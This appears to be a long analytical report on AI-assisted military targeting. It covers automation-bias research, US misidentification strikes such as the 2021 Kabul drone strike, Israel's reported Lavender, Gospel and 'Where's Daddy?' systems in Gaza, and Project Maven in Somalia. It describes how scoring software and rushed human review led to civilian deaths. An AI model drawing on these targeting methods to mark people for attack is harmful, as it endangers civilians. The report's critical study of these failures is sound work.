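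The two results are compatible because Kunar's software was equally reliable throughout, while the AI for heart recordings got steadily worse. Answering first may protect people from an occasional bad cue without helping them notice that a whole system has failed. Schlicker and colleagues caution that the decline was unusually fast and that doctors in a hospital would have more information about the patient. Even so, if a force told analysts in a targeting cell that a system was 90 per cent accurate and then moved it to a city where it performed much worse, the analysts might doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

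Separate judgements can also be useful if nobody can revise their answer after seeing the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combined answers from people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different mistakes. A force could record an analyst's verdict and the software's separately and investigate every disagreement. Comparing the verdicts would help much less if both had relied on the same wrong phone record.

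### Explanations and feedback

Developers often add explanations in the hope that reviewers will see when the machine's reasoning is poor. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and argue that most participants had no chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants found out the right answers afterwards.

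When participants received explanations but no such feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the results how reliable the AI is. They stress that this is a correlation, because none of the studies compared participants who were given feedback with participants who were not.

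A wartime reviewer is unlikely to get this kind of feedback, because the force may never find out who was a fighter. A force could partly solve this by adding old cases with established answers to the queue and telling analysts afterwards how they did.

Research on rare targets gives some support to that idea. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including one that made people answer more slowly. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts of images with frequent targets and tell people whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. If the "target" is a civilian wrongly placed on a list, a false alarm means the analyst removes a real fighter from it. Many commanders would accept some of these errors if fewer civilians died, although a fighter who goes free may also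 kill people.

### Warnings and training

*Check the box!* (2023) tested simpler instructions in an experiment on choosing job candidates with the help of AI. Some participants were told that the system could make errors, and others that they were responsible for the decision. At one level of detailed information, those warned about errors clicked an average of 22 times, compared with 12 in the control group and about 15 among those told that they were responsible. But the participants warned about errors spent only about half as long as the control group on another level, and behaviour varied widely within each group. Clicking on more records does not guarantee finding a mistake in them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that attempts to reduce errors by encouraging verification had so far been largely unsuccessful.

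The West Point results are the most encouraging sign that longer training might work, but only an experiment that trains some people and not others could confirm it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards so that users understand what a system can and cannot do. It also compares Airbus and Boeing, and concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

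One such design choice for a targeting platform is whether analysts can approve a flag with a single click or have to give a reason. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is particularly strong in rare or ambiguous cases, under time pressure, and where an interface encourages people to accept advice without giving a reason. All of these conditions could apply to a reviewer in a city at war, and officers have reportedly approved some targets in Gaza within seconds. The same paper describes a trial in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with an AI chatbot. They felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

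## How often humans misidentify civilians without AI

Knowing how often people mistake civilians for fighters without AI would make it easier to judge AI fairly, but no such rate appears to be public. Some investigations of attacks that harmed civilians have traced the harm to misidentification. The most detailed investigations concern American operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

### The Pentagon's assessments of its air war

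Azmat Khan's study of Pentagon records, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, appeared in The New York Times in December 2021. The Times requested the records under freedom of information law, then sued for them, and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. In 216 of these, the military had judged a report of civilian casualties "credible", meaning more likely than not true. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible incidents. In 35 cases they found the exact place and people who had been there, and checked their accounts against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

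According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification was involved in only 4 per cent of cases, which would be about nine of the 216. At the sites reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. If the 17 per cent refers to the 35 cases with survivors or witnesses, that is only about six incidents, so the figure is a rough estimate.

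The Pentagon's figure is probably too low, because its investigators rarely had the means to discover a misidentification. In the 1,311 assessments, they visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mainly on video, and footage that had led a strike team to mistake a family for fighters could easily mislead an investigator too. In many cases, the investigators belonged to the unit that had carried out the strike. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA and a former Pentagon adviser, wrote with a colleague in 2018 that the military was likely to undercount misidentifications systematically because it had so few troops on the ground. Central Command replied to the Times that investigators may be unable to reach a site in hostile territory.

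In early 2017, an American aircraft bombed a dark vehicle at an intersection in West Mosul because the military believed it was a car bomb. In fact, Majid Mahmoud Ahmed was using it to get his family of four away from the fighting. The strike killed all four and three other civilians.

In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building they considered an Islamic State fighting position, and struck the building. Analysts in Qatar later studied 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch screen and concluded that the object was "a person of small stature". It was a child, who died in the strike. The footage showed enough to reveal the mistake, but nobody recognised the child before the strike.

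The Times found that failing to notice civilians at all was more common than mistaking them for fighters. It was a factor in 37 per cent of the credible cases at the sites reporters visited, and in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries there. These cases overlap with those involving misidentification because one strike can involve both errors.

In the Times's sample, misidentifications were just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in hasty ones, so haste does not explain them all. One planned strike killed 16 people in East Mosul in January 2017. The military called the target a headquarters for foreign fighters, but it was three family homes. Based on 82 seconds of video, the military first rejected the report of civilian deaths. It acknowledged the deaths only in September 2020.

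### CNA's reviews of Afghanistan

Lewis's work suggests a much larger share for Afghanistan. CNA (2018) attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by American forces there to misidentification. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) attribute about half of incidents, rather than casualties, to it. The two shares could differ considerably, since a single air strike can harm dozens of people and a shooting at a checkpoint may harm only one. Lewis's earlier paper for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

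Lewis worked on all three findings, so they are not independent. The 2013 paper relies on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), for which he was the lead analyst. That study counts wounded civilians as well as dead ones, and reports that some of its data were of mixed quality or did not exist. "About half" is therefore an informed but imprecise estimate.

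The gap between half and 4 per cent may partly reflect different kinds of fighting. In Afghanistan, many misidentifications happened when troops on the ground thought someone was about to attack them, while the Times studied air strikes. Investigators in Afghanistan could also learn more. In PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, the interviewer, who had worked in Afghanistan, recalled that troops there would cordon off the scene and investigate, but that this was not happening in Iraq and Syria.

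Neither figure is an error rate, because an error rate depends on the total number of attacks. Suppose 100 attacks harm civilians, 50 of them because of misidentification. The force misidentified its target in 5 per cent of attacks if it carried out 1,000 in total, but in only 0.5 per cent if it carried out 10,000. Even that percentage could not be compared with a classifier's false positive rate, which is the proportion of civilians it wrongly labels as targets. Calculating the same rate for soldiers would require a record of every civilian they looked at and rightly decided not to shoot, and nobody keeps one.

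The international force in Afghanistan tracked the share of its operations that harmed civilians, which let it see whether the risk was rising. But that measure combined misidentification with collateral damage and left out cases where soldiers correctly held their fire.

CNA's cases are more informative about how people make these mistakes. In May 2011, soldiers at a post in Kunar province saw figures digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the figures wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. They were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack on them killed one girl and wounded four.

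### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the airport. American forces expected another attack, and in the 36 hours before their drone strike of 29 August they received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, according to U.S. Central Command (2021). The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, which The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) describes as the most common vehicle on Afghan roads.

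*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation to show how analysts interpreted what they saw in the drone footage. At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, as many as six drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla stopped there. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for an American aid group, and the Times later found that the building was his boss's home. Drones followed him for the next eight hours.

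| What the drones showed | How the military read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi collects a bag at the first building | A suspicious handover, because the airport bomber had used a computer bag | His employer's laptop |
| The car makes many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | Driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for his family |
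| A man shuts the gate behind the car | An accomplice at a staging site | Ahmadi arriving home |
| A large fireball follows the strike | Proof of explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

Some coincidences made the theory more convincing. At 11:19, men unloaded bags and jugs from the car at the aid group's office. At about the same time, a report arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul.

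At 4:51 p.m., the Corolla backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. By then, according to one official, new intelligence indicated that the attack would not come until the next day, but the team feared losing the car. The team believed only two men were present. The missile hit at 4:53 and killed three men, including Ahmadi, and seven children.

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people for the official review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his conclusion that the deaths resulted from execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence to support an existing belief. Said found no violation of the law.

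He told reporters that the forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he says the intelligence was probably sound, but analysts connected it to the wrong house and car. A rocket attack on the airport the following day supports this, because the rockets were fired from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where Ahmadi had first stopped.

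Some information that could have stopped the strike existed. When Said's team studied the footage without time pressure, they could see signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. The CIA also observed children by drone moments before impact. The teams supporting the strike cell could send it more context only through a secure chat.

Central Command said the attack was "not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to establish a pattern of life. In eight hours, analysts had many chances to see something suspicious but could not learn what Ahmadi did on an ordinary day. Hours of observation also failed to prevent civilian deaths in Raqqa in December 2016. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the American-led coalition watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at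 least seven civilians in a strike.

Analysts reported possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes of the Kabul strike, and within about three hours they had concluded that at least three children were dead. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous". The military admitted its mistake only after reporters had interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and reconstructed his day. In a village that reporters could not reach, the military might have recorded the same strike as a success.

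### Correct data that people misread or never received

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and followed fixed rules. The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a transponder signal of the kind airliners use. Aegis had not labelled the aircraft as an airliner, so the inquiry does not fully support Kahn and colleagues' description of the crew as overriding a correct identification.

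Crew members nevertheless reported a military signal and said the aircraft was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack, and the captain had only minutes to decide. The inquiry found that the system had worked as designed, and concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

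In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile. CNA reports that the operator switched the missile launchers to operate mode without examining the track or the available information identifying the jet as friendly. The system fired seconds later and killed the pilot. The operator failed to check a false label, as people with automation bias do, whereas people on the Vincennes misread accurate data. In both cases, closer attention to the available data might have prevented the deaths.

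Correct information can also fail to reach the people who need it. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that children were present, but the American troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack, never heard this. Helicopters fired on the convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, running from the vehicles.

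### Which mistakes AI could reduce

Software could probably help most by monitoring the wider scene and alerting drone operators to people approaching the target. Lewis and Ilachinski note that operators often miss these people because they zoom in just before a strike. In more than half of the cases the military deemed credible, someone entered the target area after the weapon was fired. However, these cases accounted for only 10 per cent of acknowledged civilian casualties, and most such alerts would reduce collateral damage, not misidentification. Detectors also perform worst on small, half-hidden figures, such as the child in Ramadi or the children in the Kabul courtyard.

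Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest software that warns operators when they have lost a vehicle and begun following a similar one. This could prevent some misidentifications, but it would not have saved Ahmadi, because the drones followed his car correctly all day and the mistake was suspecting it in the first place.

For the Kabul case, Lewis and Ilachinski's most useful proposal is to collect evidence that someone is harmless. They note that the American military takes account of visits to suspected enemy locations, but has no equivalent process for places that suggest a person is a civilian. Ahmadi spent much of the day at the office of a registered aid group. A program with an up-to-date map of such offices could have identified it for analysts within seconds. The analysts might still have decided that an attacker had infiltrated the group, but they would have had a reason to doubt their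 theory. This application is hypothetical, and Lewis and Ilachinski say that much more work is needed.

Fear or anger after the deaths of 13 colleagues would not affect software, but the expectations of the people using it still could. If analysts had told a program to look for white Corollas near a suspected compound, it would have flagged Ahmadi's car too. A language model asked to summarise the day's evidence might also have combined the laptop bag, the water containers and the report about supplies into the same false account. Analysts could instead ask the model for innocent explanations, though investigations of past strikes cannot show how often that would work.

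The Times found that the military had failed to detect civilians when families slept through the day during the Ramadan fast or gathered in one house for safety. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, about 200 villagers walked to four houses on its edge every night for a month to escape the fighting. American forces mistook the houses for Islamic State staging areas and bombed them, killing more than 120 people by the Times's count. In its own investigation, the military acknowledged between 7 and 24 possible civilian deaths. A language model with the relevant information could warn analysts about such habits and supply some of the cultural knowledge they lack, but a model trained on the military's own labels might learn that a crowd moving at night is a sign of an attack.

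Local people may be better than foreign troops at recognising civilians. In Afghanistan in 2010, an American sniper killed a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. The Afghan police working with the snipers realised he was a local farmer. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reports that operations with Afghan forces tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than operations by international forces alone.

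Faster software could give a reviewer more time for each decision, but commanders might use the time to attack more targets. Lewis told the Times that the military had done something similar with precision weapons, using them for strikes it might previously have considered too dangerous to civilians rather than to lower the risk of the strikes it was already making.

AI cannot make up for a lack of investigations after strikes, and that lack would also leave mistakes in its training data. If the reporters in Kabul had not investigated the strike, a training set might have included Ahmadi's actions that day as an example of how an attacker behaves.

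People can also make fewer of these mistakes without AI. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan tightened the rules on air strikes, improved training and told troops to take more time when they safely could. According to CNA, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year and continued to fall, and the changes did not appear to hinder missions or put troops at greater risk. CNA helped to design some of these changes, so its assessment is not fully independent, and other changes in the war may have contributed to the fall. Still, comparing a new AI system only with rushed or poorly trained soldiers would be misleading. In one of CNA's examples, a helicopter crew suspected that two people digging in a road often used by military forces were planting a bomb. The crew did not need to fire immediately, so they flew to a different angle and saw that the two were children.

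## Gaza: scoring people in a dense city

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza, where about 2.3 million people lived. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, reported that software had picked out many of the people to attack. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said. Even so, there is more public evidence for this case than for any other in which a military scored individuals in a crowded city.

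### Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's residents to give almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The rating estimated how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Engineers trained Lavender on data about known members, and it then searched for people with similar characteristics.

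*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, also describes these scores. It draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people. They said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his phone number or appeared in Hamas files.

Officers chose the score at which someone became a potential target. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed all the time with the threshold. The figure counts people marked, not people attacked or killed.

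Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed places as targets. Dwoskin describes it as a system that combined the results of hundreds of algorithms that searched intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the machine produced 100 a day.

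By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said Gospel found targets quickly and reduced civilian casualties, while critics called it unproven at best. This part of Gospel had an easier task than Lavender because a strip of fabric is visible from above.

Accounts of Gospel differ. Abraham says it marked buildings that, according to the army, militants operated from. The London Review of Books says Gospel tried to locate the homes of people on Lavender's list. The magazine's own sources confirmed that the military had used all three systems widely.

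"Where's Daddy?" tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one entered his family home. One officer told Abraham that he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. A Time Out (2026) review of the documentary *NAZA* also mentions a program that detects words such as "daddy" and "home", but it is unclear whether this was part of the same system.

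### How the wrong people got onto the list

B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones. If a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger, the system could keep treating the new user as the Hamas member, and the air force would bomb that person's house. Another source said that Palestinians changed phones constantly during the war, so no automatic method could reliably match numbers to people.

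Lavender also flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, relatives of militants, and police and civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. The last error may have come from the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The source thought this had also made Lavender more likely to select other civilians who communicated in similar ways.

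Pressure for more targets made the problem worse. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and the system began to flag police officers and civil-defence staff. As in the hypothetical city, the people added would more often be civilians.

According to Dwoskin, an internal audit found that some Arabic-processing systems failed to interpret key slang correctly. Hamas members often used "batikh", or watermelon, as code for a bomb, but an earlier system could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the army was training a large language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. Such a model might interpret slang much better, but using it to classify people would still require identifying who was holding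 the phone.

### What "90 per cent accurate" measured

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and concluded that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without checking the evidence behind each name. Since everyone in the sample had already been flagged, the reported 10 per cent error rate is very likely the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of civilians who were wrongly flagged. Applied to 37,000 people, that rate implies about 3,700 people wrongly flagged, or 0.16 per cent of Gaza's population.

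What the staff counted as a correct identification matters more than the size of the sample. If they checked 300 people and judged them correctly, the true figure probably lay between about 87 and 93 per cent. But a police officer or ministry clerk may be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If ten of every 90 people whom the staff confirmed were clerks, only 80 per cent of the list would have been fighters. B. took the check to mean that 90 per cent belonged to the armed wing, but the description of the sample does not establish this.

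The staff may also have relied on the same phone records as Lavender, in which case they would have missed some borrowed phones. Whenever officers lowered the threshold, the result of the earlier check no longer applied. This suggests that the 10 per cent figure was too low, although the staff may have rejected some real fighters for lack of evidence.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

According to Abraham's sources, the only identity check before the air force bombed a suspected junior militant's home was to confirm that he was male. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that the system had probably made a mistake. This check could catch a phone that a man had passed to his wife, but not one he had passed to his brother or son, which B. described as a common error. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human", spent 20 seconds on each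 target and handled dozens a day.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., describing his own work. Dwoskin's sources said that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel. At the start of the war, the military reduced the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This supports B.'s account of what the check involved, but not of how long it took. Practice may well have varied between units and from week to week.

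The military could not have reviewed all 37,000 names on Lavender's list at length in the early weeks. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each of them spent a full eight-hour shift reviewing names every day, they would finish within a day at three minutes per name, but would need about 11 weeks at five hours per name. The military could still have spent longer reviewing the people it was about to attack, since it did not attack everyone at once.

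The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The officers described what they did, not what the rules required, so their account and the IDF's description of its directives could both be accurate.

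The denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The system was first used in 2021. His team ranked the results and set a threshold, but he stressed that people took the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

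B. still trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, but people under the same strain also decided how low to set the software's threshold and how little to check its output.

### Face recognition

A soldier told Dwoskin that the IDF had obtained live photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not describe. Software compared their faces with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate to him, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether these people were still active in Hamas. A man who had left the group could therefore become a target because the software correctly matched his face to an outdated file.

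The Lieber Institute describes a large face-recognition programme at checkpoints in Gaza, which reportedly collects biometric data from Palestinians without their knowledge or consent. A false match at a checkpoint could lead soldiers to detain the wrong person, but they could still question him and examine his papers, which nobody can do if a match to his photograph leads to an air strike instead.

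Neither the soldier's impression that the matches were accurate nor the results of the American tests provide an error rate for Gaza.

### Three causes of civilian deaths

Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). Israeli military officials had long disputed the ministry's figures, but in January they reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000. The ministry does not count civilians and fighters separately, so neither figure shows how many of the dead were civilians or how often forces misidentified their targets.

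A strike may have killed civilians for one or more of three reasons: the military attacked the wrong person or place, it accepted the deaths of people near the target, or it chose to attack the target at home.

The military could identify a target correctly and still bomb a building he had left. One officer in Abraham's investigation said that a target was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the phone data behind such tracking. In its news release *Gaza*, it judged the tools not accurate enough to inform military decisions, especially after the damage to Gaza's communications network.

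The rules on bystanders were a separate matter. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It had previously allowed none for a militant of that rank. For a senior commander, it sometimes allowed more than 100. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told Dwoskin that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The IDF denies applying fixed limits to whole categories of target. It says it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm.

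Software also estimated how many bystanders a strike would kill. Abraham's sources said it took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, it counted a house of ten people as holding five. But if families leave together, half of the houses still hold ten people and the other half are empty. The tracking system sent alerts about houses that somebody had just entered, so the estimate would tend to be too low for the houses the military was about to bomb. It would fall further below the true number if displaced relatives had moved in. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. Dwoskin's sources described a different method, which combined drone footage with signals from mobile phones.

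The third cause is the decision to attack people at home. A., another officer, told Abraham the military did this as a first option because homes were easier to bomb. According to UN figures cited in the investigation, 6,120 people from 1,340 families died in the first month, more than half of all deaths. These figures are consistent with a policy of bombing homes, but they do not show whether the men the military was targeting were fighters. The IDF rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says Hamas operates from residential buildings. Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas places military assets among civilians, but said the army routinely attacked suspected militants in homes with no military activity.

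A simple calculation shows why the causes need separating. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. A. used the same one-to-ten ratio as an example.

| | 10% of marked men are civilians | 50% of marked men are civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed as mistaken targets | 10 | 50 |
| Others killed in those mistaken strikes | 100 | 500 |
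| Civilians killed beside real fighters | 900 | 500 |
| All civilian deaths | 1,010 | 1,050 |
| Share that perfect identification would prevent | 11% | 52% |

At the reported error rate, perfect identification would have prevented only about one in nine of these deaths. Attacking the same men when they were alone would have prevented 1,000 of the 1,010, even with the same mistakes in the list, though it might have been slower and sometimes impossible. If the error rate was much higher than reported, misidentification could account for most of the civilian deaths.

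### Software, rules and scale

The Outside the Beltway blog post *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* argues that humans made all the decisions that mattered. The officers' accounts considerably support this argument. Before the war, the army generally attacked only senior militants in their homes. After 7 October it decided to extend this practice to every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever his rank. Abraham reports that this left the army with tens of thousands of people to find, so it turned to software.

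B. also said that after the first week the army kept the software but cut the number of civilians whom officers could kill with each junior militant from 15 to five. This made it "really difficult for us to attack", he said, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The army later raised the number again. If B. is right, the limit on civilian deaths had a large effect on how many homes the military bombed, whatever the quality of Lavender's scores.

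The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) makes a related point in the military's defence. It argues that estimating collateral damage, which the army calls "naza" for short, is not evidence of targeting civilians. An estimate can lead planners to choose another weapon or angle of attack. According to the article, the more important dispute is about which limits the military set, how reliable its estimates were and what it did as it approached those limits.

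Ben Daniel argues that blaming human decisions alone overlooks scale. He cites an account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told, two days into the war, that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. In Ben Daniel's view, AI supplied the targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. RUSI also concludes that Israel's use of AI had more to do with speed than accuracy.

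The scale argument does not depend on Lavender making many mistakes. If analysts could have investigated only a few hundred junior militants by hand, software that found 30,000 real ones would still have led to many more strikes on family homes. It is uncertain what the military would have done without Lavender. According to the account Ben Daniel cites, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings, so the air force might have bombed with even less intelligence.

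The software is also difficult to separate from the rules, because people built some of their decisions into it, including whom to label as a Hamas operative and what score was high enough. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis concluding that Lavender violates the law of war.

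Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary, go further than any of these explanations and conclude that Israel killed civilians intentionally. They note that a UN commission and leading human rights groups have described the campaign as genocide. If Abraham and Szor are right, better identification would not have protected the civilians whom the military meant to kill. The IDF says it directs its strikes only at military targets.

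### What the officers could know

For the film, Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the 24 may include some or all of the six in the 2024 investigation. Dwoskin's interviews and those in the London Review of Books provide further support, although some of the anonymous sources could be the same people.

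Officers who used a system can say which checks they made and what their orders were. When several of them describe the same shortcut to different journalists, it is more likely that the shortcut existed. Some were also admitting to conduct that could harm their reputations or expose them to prosecution. But Abraham and Szor chose not to dwell on the officers' motives, and outsiders cannot question anonymous witnesses or check which unit they served in.

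Critics of the film have focused on what its witnesses could have seen. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm fed into decisions that others made. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of those decisions. This objection is stronger against claims about commanders' intentions than against B.'s account of his own 20-second checks, because an officer can know how briefly he looked at a name without knowing why a commander approved the strike.

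The sources also disagree about timing. E., another officer, told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, and added tens of thousands of marked people to the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. is right about when the strikes ended, far fewer of them may have relied on unchecked scores than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

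Interviews cannot settle this without strike records, and even those may not show who died. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after such strikes to learn whether it had killed the target and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army stopped doing this for junior militants to save time. It often did not know whether the man it had marked was dead, so it had little chance of finding out afterwards whether he had been a fighter.

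## American operations in Syria, Somalia and Iran

American forces have used Project Maven's software in combat since 2017, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes relied on it, so outsiders rely on counts of strikes and deaths over time and on reconstructions of individual attacks. The best documented of these destroyed a primary school in Iran on 28 February 2026.

### Somalia before and after Maven

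According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven reached American special forces at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) used records from the monitoring group Airwars to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

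| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Software that helps a force find more targets can raise the civilian death toll even if no single strike becomes more dangerous.

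The evidence that strikes became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce the difference.

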